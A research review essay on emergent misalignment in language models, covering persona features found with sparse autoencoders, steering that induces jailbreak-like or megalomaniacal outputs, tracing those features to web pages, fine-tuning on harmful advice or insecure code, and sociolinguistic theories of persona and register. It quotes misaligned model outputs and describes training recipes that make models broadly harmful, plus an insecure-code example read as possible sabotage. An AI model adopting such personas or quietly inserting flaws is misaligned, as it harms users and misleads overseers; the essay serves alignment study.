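To find out which documents persona features come from, researchers first need features shown to cause harmful answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such features in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, with 5,400 examples per subject. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on good advice about the same subjects. Misalignment rates were between 17% and 35% after training on harmful advice, and at most 0.4% after training on good advice.

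They then ran both versions on 44 test questions and computed for each SAE feature *i*:

Δᵢ = (mean activation in the harmful version) − (mean activation in the harmless version)

For example, both versions were trained on medical questions, so a feature for medicine should have a Δ near zero. This comparison is cleaner than one with the original model, which had no extra training on medicine.

Most of the features with large differences had no obvious connection to harm, and many just tracked the layout of a conversation. Among the rest, the harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play in all four models. It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the Assistant's identity.

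The researchers read short descriptions of the top 200 features for each subject, many of them written by a language model, and selected about 30 features per model for steering. They looked for descriptions that mentioned topics such as jailbreaks, toxic content, deception or mockery. This partly determined which themes they would find, because a feature for ordinary first-person narrative had little chance of being selected, even if it caused harm. As a check, they steered three models with 50 randomly chosen features each. These features almost never produced coherent misalignment, so the selection probably didn't miss many strong features.

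Of the 126 features tested, 25 made a harmless model misaligned. The table gives the strongest feature for each model, at a strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Misalignment rate when steered | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
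| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Megalomaniacal Declarations | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic Praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian Strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The Gemma 3 feature resembles the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. It activates on requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. When steered with it, the model proposed cruel plans in a cynical voice, though the model sometimes added that the plans were hypothetical. The Gemma 2 feature produced lines like "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Subtracting this feature from the version of Gemma 2 trained on bad medical advice cut the misalignment rate from 27.5% to 0.4%.

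Two weaker features are more interesting for the register account. One, in Gemma 3, is labeled "Informal Expressive Register". Adding it gave a misalignment rate of 11.7%, and subtracting it from the model trained on bad medical advice lowered the rate from 35% to 12.5%. However, its longer description is about passages that specify a role or voice to adopt, and the feature makes words such as "sarcastic", "angrily" and "tweets" more likely. Persona and register may coincide in this feature, or its label may just be loose.

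The other is Gemma 2's "Collective Mobilization Rhetoric", which responds to commands and to appeals using "we". Adding it gave a rate of 31.3%. Commands and first-person plurals are grammatical features that linguists count, but the description also mentions urgency and conflict. Testing the feature on a charity appeal would help show which part of the description matters.

### Ranking a million web pages

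The training data of these four models is not public, so Vetter and colleagues instead used web pages from Dolma 3, the open corpus behind OLMo-3. They sampled one million pages, divided equally among 24 topics. For each of 23 of the harmful features, they then ranked the pages by the feature's average activation over all the tokens of the page.

Ranking documents by a feature's average activation favours properties that run through a whole text, as register features do, over those that appear in one place, as many genre features do. If a feature has an activation of 2 on every token of a 1,000-token blog post, the post scores 2. If the feature has an activation of 10 throughout a villain's 50-token speech in a story of the same length, and is otherwise inactive, the story scores only 0.5.

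The researchers treated the top 1,000 pages for each feature as typical of it. They found several recurring kinds of content, which fall into two patterns.

In the first pattern, the pages are about villains or domination and come mostly from a few topics. The villain pages include role-play, fiction and character descriptions on fan sites. Gemma 3's Harmful Jailbreak Persona is the clearest case. These pages look like a genre, or a small family of genres, since a character profile on a fan site is a conventional kind of text with a fixed purpose.

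The pages about domination fit less well. They include first-person accounts of abuse and reports about vigilantes that present harm as self-defence. An abuser's boast and a victim's memoir share a subject, but they take opposite stances and belong to different genres. A similar feature in Llama responds to descriptions of gaslighting and abusive relationships, and steering with it produced a misalignment rate of 20.8%. Text that describes cruelty may therefore contribute to a feature that makes a model harmful, even when no cruel person is speaking.

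In the second pattern, the pages differ widely in topic and genre but share irony, mockery or cynical criticism. With 24 equally common topics, a feature unrelated to topic would draw about 4% of its pages from each. For some of the sarcasm and jailbreak features, no topic supplied more than 10%. The sarcastic pages share something closer to a stance than to a register in Biber and Conrad's sense, because sarcasm is not tied to a single situation and appears in reviews, political posts and fiction.

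Register may still matter. Across all the features, the top pages came mostly from blogs and opinion posts on political or moral questions, along with the fan pages. Opinion writing is a register that gives people occasion to be scornful. Comparing sarcastic opinion posts with sincere ones would show whether the features depend on the attitude or the register.

Adult pages give the best hint that register alone can activate a persona feature. Few of them activated any given feature, but those that did activated it strongly. Some matched the feature in content, such as stories about coercion. Others activated it through the urgent call-to-action language of adult advertising, which has nothing to do with cruelty.

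### Topics are not genres

The evidence for calling the first pattern a genre is weaker than it may appear, because the study measured topics, not genres. The topic label "Literature" covers a novel, a review of the novel and an essay about its author. The labels came with the corpus, whose developers divided the web pages by topic and not by format (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

The researchers could have tested this more directly, because WebOrganizer, the tool they used, can also sort pages by format (*Organize the Web*, 2025). *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) applied both its topic and format labels to documents from an earlier version of Dolma. Running the format classifier on the top 1,000 pages for each feature would show whether villain features activate more on certain formats and whether sarcasm features activate regardless of format. Scoring the same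 pages on Biber's dimensions would test the same for register. For now, both judgements depend on the researchers' reading of the pages.

The ranking also can't establish that these pages created the features. It identifies text that a finished model represents as villainous or sarcastic, but the model may have learned to do this from other text. A history of a dictatorship could have taught it about domination without ranking highly, because most of the history's sentences are about dates and places. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that nobody knows whether any particular page was in the four models' training data. Dividing the sample equally among topics is another problem, because training data covers topics very unequally.

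*Concept Influence* (2026) comes closer to measuring causation. It adapts influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected what a model learned, to apply to a direction or an SAE feature. The paper also proves that common rankings by projection roughly approximate this estimate, which gives these simpler methods some support. However, its experiments used fine-tuning datasets, which are far smaller than pre-training corpora.

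Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the raw top 1,000 pages for a feature, and the feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. In eight cases it was among the 200 most strengthened features. Further training on such pages can therefore strengthen an existing feature, which makes it more plausible that similar pages helped to form it.

### Can the pages themselves misalign a model?

The researchers next asked whether fine-tuning on these pages would make a model misaligned. They chose one feature each from Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama, and took the 50,000 pages that most activated each feature. They filtered these pages for quality and harmful content. For each remaining page, a language model wrote a user question that the page could plausibly answer, and the researchers kept the best 1,000 question-page pairs.

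They made two datasets from these pairs. For the first, GPT-4o-mini removed menus, share buttons and other debris from the page, with instructions to preserve its content and tone. For the second, synthetic dataset, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer, using the page only as inspiration. As a control, they also made synthetic pairs from randomly chosen pages. The table shows the results for 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters.

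| Training data | Gemma 2: misaligned / incoherent | Gemma 3: misaligned / incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned human-written pages | 2.3% / 73.3% | 4.6% / 32.1% |
| Synthetic pairs from the same pages | 6.3% / 16.3% | 10.4% / 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs from random pages | 3.8% / 9.2% | 4.0% / 8.8% |

The human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. The synthetic pairs made them misaligned but left most of their answers coherent, although the 10.4% misalignment rate is well below the rates that harmful advice produced with five times as many examples. The synthetic data also worked across models. After Gemma 2 was trained on pairs from Gemma 3's pages at a medium learning rate, 10.8% of its answers were misaligned and only 5% were incoherent. Because the effect transferred, it probably depends on the content of the pairs rather than on a peculiarity of one model's features.

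Human writing may still be able to misalign a model. Incoherent answers don't count as misaligned, so a model that mostly produces nonsense gives few answers that could count. At a tenth of the learning rate, the gap in Gemma 3 disappeared, with 2.5% misaligned answers after the human-written pages and 2.1% after the synthetic pairs. No run trained a model on human-written pages strongly enough to have a clear effect while keeping it coherent.

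Wang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten human-written datasets, some of which contained insecure code or wrong answers to maths problems. Once they excluded models that had become too incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. When GPT-4o made barely noticeable edits to four of the datasets, both incoherence and misalignment fell. Phrasing written by a model therefore seems to protect coherence without itself causing misalignment. But these datasets contained ordinary mistakes and no villains, so they are a weak test of harmful human writing.

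### How much does the choice of pages matter?

Synthetic pairs from the selected pages produced more misalignment than pairs from random pages. Across both Gemma models and two learning rates, the selected pages led to 50 misaligned answers out of 960 (5.2%), and the random pages led to 45 out of 1,920 (2.3%). After adjusting for model and learning rate, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected pages (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

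The true uncertainty is larger because each result comes from a single training run and only eight questions, with 30 answers to each, and answers to the same question tend to be alike. Only one of the four comparisons was significant on its own. Vetter and colleagues screened the selected pages for harmful content but describe no such screening for the random ones, so some of the difference may come from the screening rather than the persona features. Random pages that had passed the same screening would have been a fairer control.

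The researchers conclude that the content contributes the larger share of the effect. This holds for Gemma 3, where random pages gave 4.0% and selected pages 10.4%, but not for Gemma 2, where random pages gave 3.8% and selected pages 6.3%. The effect of random pages is unexpected and may come from the instructions, which told GPT-4o-mini not to add warnings, soften or moralise. Answers without warnings could make a model less cautious even when their subject is harmless.

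### Attaching a persona to the Assistant

Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pairs may have worked better because of how the answers were structured or because a language model phrased them. The question-and-answer format alone can't explain the difference, because the cleaned pages were also presented as answers to questions. But a blog page rarely answers a question directly if a model invents the question afterwards, whereas GPT-4o-mini wrote its new answers to do so. Those answers were also in a chat model's prose, so the experiment changed both structure and phrasing at once. To separate the two, the researchers propose testing human-written answers with the same content.

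They also suggest that the whole pattern arises because fine-tuning links the Assistant's role to a persona the model formed in pre-training, rather than teaching it a new one, and a synthetic pair efficiently indicates which persona to link. On this account, an answer in which the Assistant recommends tyranny is evidence that the Assistant is a tyrant, while a story about a tyrant only adds to what the model knows about tyrants.

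This fits the persona selection model. It also fits the early appearance of persona vectors, since the personas would have to exist before fine-tuning could attach them to anything. But the experiment did not test it directly, and Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

If the explanation is right, the stance and content of a training example determine which persona feature it activates, and its register helps determine whether the model treats it as something the Assistant would say. A tyrant's speech in the style of a novel and the same ideas in the style of a chat answer should then activate much the same persona feature when the model reads them, but only training on the chat answer should change how the Assistant behaves afterwards.

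## Is a persona more than a register?

If a tyrant from a novel started answering questions in a chat window, readers would recognise the same character in a new register, which suggests that a persona is more than a register. But many linguists who study identity think that people recognise a kind of speaker by a way of speaking, and that the persona consists of that way of speaking.

### How a way of speaking becomes a kind of person

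The linguistic anthropologist Asif Agha argued in "Voice, Footing, Enregisterment" (2005) that contrasts between registers point to contrasts between kinds of speaker. Legal jargon brings a lawyer to mind even when the person using it isn't one. *Registers in Circulation* describes a register as a cultural model that links features of communication to types of speaker, activities and values. People have to construct this link, and it works only for those who recognise it. Nakassis (2026), in *Person-Indexing Registers, Idiolect, Subjectivity*, adds that some registers, such as legalese and slang, evoke a type of person, while others evoke one individual. He sees no sharp boundary between the two.

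These authors use "register" broadly enough to include what Biber and Conrad call dialects, so Agha's claim links personas to registers partly by definition.

Other linguists explain the link between language and persona through stance. In *Constructing social identity*, Ochs (1993) describes how people construct identities by performing social acts and displaying attitudes. Kiesling explains in *The 'Gay Voice' and 'Brospeak'* that the link between language and identity is usually indirect. In one of Ochs's examples, the Japanese particle "wa" at the end of a sentence expresses refinement, and it also sounds feminine because Japanese culture associates refinement with femininity.

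According to Du Bois, a speaker who takes a stance simultaneously evaluates something, takes up a position toward it, and sides with or against the other person. Stances that someone takes repeatedly may harden into a recognisable style, a process linguists call stance accretion. *Multiple Social Routes* treats this as a hypothesis to test and gives the example of features that people use to sound tough and that eventually sound working-class. Holmes-Elliott and Levon (2017) summarise Kiesling as treating stance as the basic building block of stylistic variation. Eckert (2019), in *The limits of meaning*, argues that style in turn creates a persona, which signals what kind of person someone claims to be in the situation.

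Kiesling applies the theory to two American stereotypes. The "bro" judges things positively, commits himself to little and sides with his listeners. The gay "diva" is critical, emphatic and aloof, the opposite on all three counts. Kiesling stresses that these are cultural stereotypes, not descriptions of how straight or gay men talk.

The theory suits language models, which learn about speakers only from text. If a persona is a pattern of stances in language, a model that has learned the pattern has learned the persona. But this supports linking personas to stance more than to register in Biber's sense. It also gives little support to counting grammatical features, because Kiesling argues that a form's social meaning doesn't follow directly from how often a group uses it.

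Eckert gives two examples of the problem. Defendants in sexual assault hearings often use passives that leave out the person responsible, and so do scientists describing an experiment. These passives would raise both groups' scores on Biber's fifth dimension, although the defendants are avoiding blame and the scientists are following a convention. In an experiment Eckert describes, listeners found "-in'" (as in "talkin'") condescending when they took the speaker for an educated northerner. When they took the speaker for a southerner, they thought the standard "-ing" sounded like the speaker was trying too hard. The listeners' idea of the persona affected what the form meant to them, so they can't have derived the persona from that form alone.

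### Personas specified as rates

Developers often test customer-service agents on simulated customers, which are language models told to play a certain kind of person. The instructions usually consist of adjectives and background details. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) instead applied the sociolinguistic theory and specified each persona by eight features of its writing: questions, hedges, politeness markers, fillers such as "umm", words in capitals, internet abbreviations, message length, and positive or negative emotion. A linguist set each feature to none, low, medium or high for eight customers, including an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer.

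The researchers collected 4,103 usable conversations between the simulated customers and five agents. They compared the customers' messages by the short strings of letters they contained, and measured how well similarity identified the persona:

AUC = P(two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas)

An AUC of 0.5 means the personas are indistinguishable, and 1 means they are perfectly separable. The average was close to 0.5 with conventional descriptions. Specifying the rates made the personas moderately distinguishable for all five agents. For most models, it also brought the order of the personas on each feature closer to the specification. The effect was strongest in gpt-5-mini and slight in two Gemini models, so it did not simply increase with a model's general ability.

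This shows that rates can produce more distinct speakers than a description of their character can. However, the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rates, because the new instructions also included rules against the models' Assistant habits. Customers that followed the rates didn't always sound natural.

More importantly, both measures capture only style. Two customers with the same writing habits would count as one persona even if one wanted a refund and the other was committing fraud. In the paper's illustration, the anxious customer thinks the failed payment is their own fault, while the frustrated customer blames the company, but the eight features don't record this difference.

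### A proposal from linguistic anthropology

Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, propose looking inside models for the connections between language and culture that linguistic anthropologists study. They include indexicality, the way a linguistic form points to a context or a kind of speaker. They argue that this research could help anthropologists understand how such connections are organised, and help developers build models that suit people with different ways of speaking.

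Jones and colleagues illustrate the approach with a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney. When Roose asked for that name, the chatbot refused but softened the refusal with an apology and a reason, as politeness theory predicts people will. Jones and colleagues infer from such exchanges that the model had fairly robust representations of social conventions. They did not examine any activations, so this inference is a hypothesis for research on the model's internals to test.

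The conversation also illustrates a difficulty for the register account. The chatbot kept to conventional grammar and put emojis in nearly every message, while its stance toward Roose changed from polite refusal to anger and later to declarations of love. One notorious transcript is weak evidence, but it shows how much a speaker's apparent attitude can change within the same sort of online chat.

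### The same speaker in different situations

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, who train models on an invented persona, define a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, yet keep the same values. On this definition, the situation and the persona together predict what the person writes. If a persona were nothing more than a register, knowing the persona would add nothing once the situation was known:

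P(text | situation, persona) = P(text | situation)

Suppose two pension advisers each write to a client, "I'd move the money before April. Ring me if anything isn't clear." One believes this is good advice, and the other wants the commission. Their messages are identical, so they have the same score on every register dimension. The advisers differ in what they would write to a client who would lose money by moving it. A single message may not reveal the persona, but a collection of messages to different clients probably would.

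As with the insecure code, one could call selling and advising different situations, but if a speaker's private aims count as part of the situation, a persona is a register by definition.

Sociolinguists often draw the line between persona and register differently. In Podesva's *Three Sources of Stylistic Meaning*, a medical student called Heath recorded himself with a patient and at a barbecue with friends. In the clinic, he pronounced his final *t*s and *d*s clearly, often used rising intonation and kept his falsetto restrained. Podesva interprets this style as a "caring doctor" persona. At the barbecue, Heath dropped those consonants more often but exaggerated them when he did pronounce them. He also used strong falling intonation and a more extreme falsetto, in a style that Podesva calls his "diva" persona.

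Podesva describes Heath as having two personas, while under Minder and colleagues' definition he has one, which responds differently to patients and friends. They disagree only about what to call a persona. Minder and colleagues' definition is more useful for AI safety because it covers both situations, and a model that is considerate in one setting might still be malicious in another.

Podesva's recordings also show that the situation doesn't fully determine the style. Heath's diva features clustered at particular moments of the barbecue, such as when he told a story about children threatening to shoot him while he was rollerblading, whereas Biber and Conrad's register features run through a whole text. If personas in writing also appear only in some passages, averaging activations over a document could hide them. The comparison is imperfect because intonation and falsetto leave no direct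 trace in text.

### One trait in three formats

If a persona is more than the form of a text, a vector for it should work in several forms. In OLMo-3, the "evil" vectors from description, dialogue and narration did so in eight of nine combinations.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues say the pattern replicates in Apertus-8B, but in their figures format has a stronger influence there. The table gives the average steering effects in that model.

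| Vector extracted from | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Dialogue | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 |
| Narration | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

In Apertus, the most effective vector for each format was the one from that format. In OLMo-3, this was true only for description. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 17 to 32 points in Apertus, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the Apertus results suggest that each vector combines something general with something specific to its format.

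The angles between the vectors point the same way. In both models, any two of the three had a cosine similarity below 0.5. To see what this could mean, suppose that two vectors of length 1 consist of a shared part *s* and format-specific parts *f*₁ and *f*₂, all at right angles:

*v*₁ = *s* + *f*₁ and *v*₂ = *s* + *f*₂, so *v*₁ · *v*₂ = ‖*s*‖²

The cosine similarity is then the proportion of each vector's squared length that comes from the shared part. A value below 0.5 would mean that more than half of each vector's squared length is specific to that vector. Some of the specific part may be noise, because only 14% of the dialogue pairs passed the filters for trait and coherence, compared with 72% of the descriptive pairs.

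The vectors also produced somewhat different kinds of evil. In OLMo-3, steering with the dialogue vector led to more harm in the name of ideals and very little harm for pleasure, while in Apertus it led to more harm for pleasure. This difference suggests that dialogue itself does not favour one kind of evil.

Shared content could explain why the vectors transfer. The researchers based all three sets of prompts on the same idea of evil, and each set contrasted a character who hurts people with one who doesn't. A direction that only tracked mentions of injury and theft would also work in every format. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the vectors respond as strongly to a victim's memoir or a crime report, where the writer describes harm without being malicious. The existing test shows that the "evil" vector isn't just a by-product of one format, but it doesn't show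 that the vector represents a character.

### Tone and concept features

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders to break personas in Gemma-3-4B-IT into smaller parts. The model answered emotional messages as the default Assistant or as one of four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. In a third setting, it wrote stories. The researchers collected features from the boundary between the user's turn and the model's, and from the words "you" and "I". They discarded features that were rarely active, did not distinguish the settings or depended on the exact wording of the instructions.

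They then added and subtracted each remaining feature while the model wrote, and grouped the features by their effects. A language model described the effects, and the researchers checked the descriptions and assigned labels. This left 108 features at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. The table shows the four main groups.

| Group | Effect on the text | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
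|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | More vivid and literary writing | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | A more formal, childlike or gritty voice, for example | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept | Objects and qualities from a field such as animals or teaching | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | Offers of help, commentary on the task or admissions of being an AI | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Danilov and colleagues say that tone features shape the register of the voice, although some of these features would count as style in Biber and Conrad's terms. Concept features mostly appear in later layers. Between layers 17 and 22, the number of tone features in the role-played characters fell from 31 to 20, while the number of concept features rose from 12 to 26. When the model role-plays a dog, it therefore represents what the character is as well as how it talks.

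At the two later layers, Assistant-inducing features were active for the Assistant and, more weakly, for the role-played characters, but not in stories. A character in a story therefore seems to lack the connection to the Assistant that role-played characters have, even if it sounds like one of them. The comparison isn't exact, because the story prompts did not use the same four characters.

Stories also had features that fit the definition of genre. About 60% of the features found only in stories were active when the researchers asked the model for a story, but not when it had to continue one already begun. These features seem to be involved in starting a story, much as "Dear Mr Hallam" belongs at the start of a letter.

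This is fairly good evidence that a persona includes more than tone. It is weaker evidence about values, the part of a persona that matters most for safety, because none of the four characters differed from the others mainly in values. A concept feature for teaching helps distinguish a teacher from a janitor, but wouldn't distinguish a kind teacher from a cruel one.

### Personas with opposite preferences

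Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied personas that want different things. They repeatedly offered two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, a choice between two tasks. From these choices, they calculated a utility for each task, which is a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. They then trained a probe to predict the utility from the activations *x* at the end of the task's text:

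predicted utility = *w* · *x* + *b*

The direction *w* is the preference vector. With no persona prompt, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

The researchers next prompted Gemma to adopt other personas, without retraining the probe. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's own preferences, though only weakly (+0.24, or about 6% of the variation). A probe that always predicted the Assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance, because the evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's.

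Steering had a much larger effect. The researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Reversing the signs raised the probability of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six personas. The same vector therefore affects the choices of personas with different preferences.

The experiment most relevant to registers used prepared answers, some harmful and some harmless. On average, the probe scored the harmful answers 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones when Gemma was the Assistant, and 1.15 points higher when Gemma had the evil persona. The answers' grammar can't explain the reversal, because only the persona prompt changed.

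The words of that prompt might explain the change instead. To check, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on a separate text-embedding model, which turns a text into numbers that represent its content. This probe also rated the harmful answers lower under the Assistant, by 3.23 points. Under the evil persona the gap shrank to 1.01 points but didn't reverse, so the content of the conversation seems to explain only part of the change.

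The preference vector isn't a persona, but seems to represent how much the current persona favours something. In open-ended writing, adding it made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that interpretability researchers should distinguish a model's properties from those of the characters it generates. The vector is a useful example because it is a property of the model, even though the preferences are the character's.

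These results are the best evidence here that a persona is more than a register, because they concern what a speaker favours rather than how the speaker sounds. They don't show that preferences and register are independent. The evil persona may also write differently from the Assistant, and the researchers did not count grammatical features. They could test for independence by giving Gemma personas that share a register but want opposite things, like the two pension advisers.

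### A direct test of the middle version

Under the middle version of the proposal, a text's scores on Biber's dimensions help predict which persona features it activates. Testing this requires measuring both in the same texts, which no published study appears to have done as of December 2026. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues predicted registers from activations without measuring personas. Vetter and colleagues ranked web pages by persona features but did not score them on Biber's dimensions.

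The materials already exist. Researchers could take several thousand of CORE's register-labelled pages, each at least 400 words long. They could label each page's topic and calculate its six scores, *D*₁ to *D*₆, from BiberPlus's counts. They could then run OLMo-3 on every page and average the model's activations over the page's tokens. Projecting this average onto a persona vector gives one number per page, *p*.

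A linear regression would then estimate how well the scores and the topic predict that number:

*p* = *a* + *b*₁*D*₁ + … + *b*₆*D*₆ + topic effect + error

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average *p*)

*R*² is the proportion of the variation in *p* that the regression explains. Here is the calculation for four pages and one dimension, with invented numbers.

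| Invented page | Score on the first dimension | Projection on "evil" | Predicted projection | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | +20 | 2 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Personal blog | +10 | 3 | 1.8 | +1.2 |
| News report | −10 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Encyclopedia article | −20 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The average projection is 1, and the best-fitting line is *p* = 1 + 0.08*D*₁. The squared errors add up to 3.6 and the squared differences from the average add up to 10, so *R*² = 1 − 3.6/10 = 0.64. In this example, one register dimension explains 64% of the variation in the projections. A real study would fit the regression on some pages and calculate *R*² on others, since a regression usually fits the data used to estimate it better than it fits new data.

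Even a high *R*² could be misleading. Forum posts may be about politics more often than encyclopedia articles are, in which case the dimension scores would partly reflect topic. The researchers should therefore measure how much the scores add to a regression that already includes topic. They should also repeat the analysis with random directions, because register probably affects much of a model's activity and the dimension scores might predict projections onto almost any direction. The activations should vary about as much along the random directions as along the persona vector. Otherwise, the scores could predict projections onto the persona vector better simply because the random directions capture little besides noise.

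Suppose topic alone explains 20% of the variation. The next table gives three invented outcomes and what each would suggest.

| Variation that register adds for the persona direction | Variation it adds for random directions | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | The persona direction has a special connection with register |
| 30% | 28% | Register affects activations generally, with little special connection to the persona |
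| 4% | 5% | The persona direction mostly tracks something that the register scores miss |

The first outcome would support the middle version, but it wouldn't prove that a persona is only a register, because hostile people may post more often in forums than in encyclopedias. Researchers could test for this by rewriting the pages. They could change a page's stance while keeping its dimension scores nearly constant, as in Pike's threatening letter, and separately change its register while keeping its stance. If the projection changed with the stance but not with the register, the original correlation would be due mainly to which attitudes are common in which registers.

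The third outcome would count against the middle version, unless the projections were too noisy for anything to predict. To check, the researchers could split each page in half and correlate the projections of the two halves. Suppose the correlation were 0.6, another invented number. By a standard formula, the reliability of the full-page projection would be (2 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75. Even perfect predictors could then explain only about 75% of the variation, but an added 4% would still be very small.

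Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three "evil" vectors would allow a more precise test. Researchers could estimate the part the vectors share and the part specific to each format, then run the regression on each part separately. If a persona is more than a register, the dimension scores should predict the format-specific parts much better than the shared part.

If the middle version is correct, steering a model toward a persona should also change the register of what it writes. To test this, researchers could steer OLMo-3 toward evil on neutral prompts, score the resulting texts on the six dimensions, and compare them with texts written under random steering of the same strength. If the evil score rose while the dimension scores stayed the same, the model would have changed persona without changing register.

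## Does the register of fine-tuning data affect how far misalignment spreads?

If fine-tuning changes the Assistant mainly when the training answers resemble what the Assistant would write, the same bad advice should cause broader misalignment in some forms than in others. Researchers have tested this by rewriting training examples while trying to preserve their content, and by changing mainly their tone. The form of the examples matters a lot, but the experiments that show this most clearly changed much more than the register.

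Register, task and data format are easy to confuse. Suppose a patient asks a model whether to stop taking an antidepressant. The model could answer in chatty or formal prose, and those answers would differ in register. If the patient instead pastes in a leaflet and asks for a summary, the task changes. If a developer stores the advice as a Python function, the data format changes, and so do the register and the task. The table shows what the main experiments varied.

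| Change to the training examples | Register | Task | Data format | Content or stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice recast as code | Changed | Changed | Changed | Mostly the same |
| Swearing added | Changed | Same | Same | Somewhat ruder |
| Warmer wording | Changed | Same | Same | More validating |
| Unpopular tastes instead of popular ones | Same | Same | Same | Changed |
| Answers about excrement instead of ordinary ones | Slightly changed | Same | Same | Changed |
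| Harmful summaries instead of harmful advice | Probably changed | Changed | Same | Harmful in both |

### Advice as code, and code as advice

For *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li and colleagues rewrote three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, turning bad medical advice and statements of unpopular taste into code, and insecure code into advice.

In one of the original examples about taste, a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and the Assistant answers, "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos." In the code version, the user asks for a function called `preferred_music_style()` that returns the model's favourite kind of music, and the Assistant writes one that returns the same sentence.

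The researchers fine-tuned models on both versions and measured misalignment with Betley and colleagues' questions. Rewriting lowered the misalignment rate for every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

Li and colleagues suggest that advice causes more misalignment than code because it is closer in form to the test questions. This fits the medical and aesthetic datasets, which became less like the test questions when rewritten as code and caused less misalignment. But rewriting the insecure code as advice made it more like the test questions and also reduced misalignment, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation.

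The rewriting may also have changed the Assistant's apparent intent. In the published example of insecure code, the Assistant completes a program that checks whether a web address belongs to the user's company. Its search pattern contains a dot that matches any character, so an attacker's lookalike address could pass the check. The Assistant doesn't mention the flaw in the original, but in the advice version it points out the dot and calls fixing it "unnecessary fussiness". The original could be sabotage, whereas the advice is more likely to be carelessness. In the medical data, the rewriting replaces a user who is worried about donating blood with a set of fields such as `takes_dietary_supplement`, so the Assistant is no longer misleading a particular person.

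It is also possible that any rewriting weakens a dataset. Paraphrasing the examples without changing their form would have been a useful control.

### Do misalignment directions converge?

The form of the data also affects what changes inside the model. Researchers can compute a misalignment direction from a fine-tuned model much as they compute a persona vector. Adding this direction induces misaligned answers, and removing it reduces them.

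Soligo, Turner and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same direction. Li and colleagues report that the cosine similarities in the team's earlier work were mostly above 0.8. Soligo and Turner's team suggest this happens because general misalignment fits the data better and is more robust to disturbances than misalignment limited to the subject of the training data. They could train a model to be harmful only on that subject, but they had to add a penalty to the training. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (2025), Arturi, Zhang and colleagues report a similar convergence in the changes to the models' parameters. When they blended the parameters of models trained on different narrow datasets, the blended models were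 still coherent and broadly misaligned.

If all harmful datasets led to the same direction, the register of the data might affect how quickly a model became misaligned but not what it learned. Li and colleagues point out that the three datasets behind the convergence claim, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, all consist of advice, so they computed directions for other kinds of data. The table gives the cosine similarity between each direction and the one from ordinary bad medical advice, averaged over the layers of Qwen2.5-32B.

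| Content | Chat form | Code form |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 1 (the same direction) | +0.46 |
| Unpopular tastes | +0.80 | −0.12 |

Medical advice is more similar to opinions about music written in the same form than to medical advice written as code. Content still matters, since the medical code is closer to the medical advice than the aesthetic code is. In a second model, Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of +0.77, while insecure code had a similarity of −0.04 with medical advice and +0.18 with financial advice.

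Noise could explain some of the low similarities, because recasting advice as code made the models less misaligned, and a direction is harder to estimate from a model that rarely misbehaves. But noise should push similarities toward zero, and the similarity between medical advice and the aesthetic code was negative in every layer, ranging from −0.31 to −0.06.

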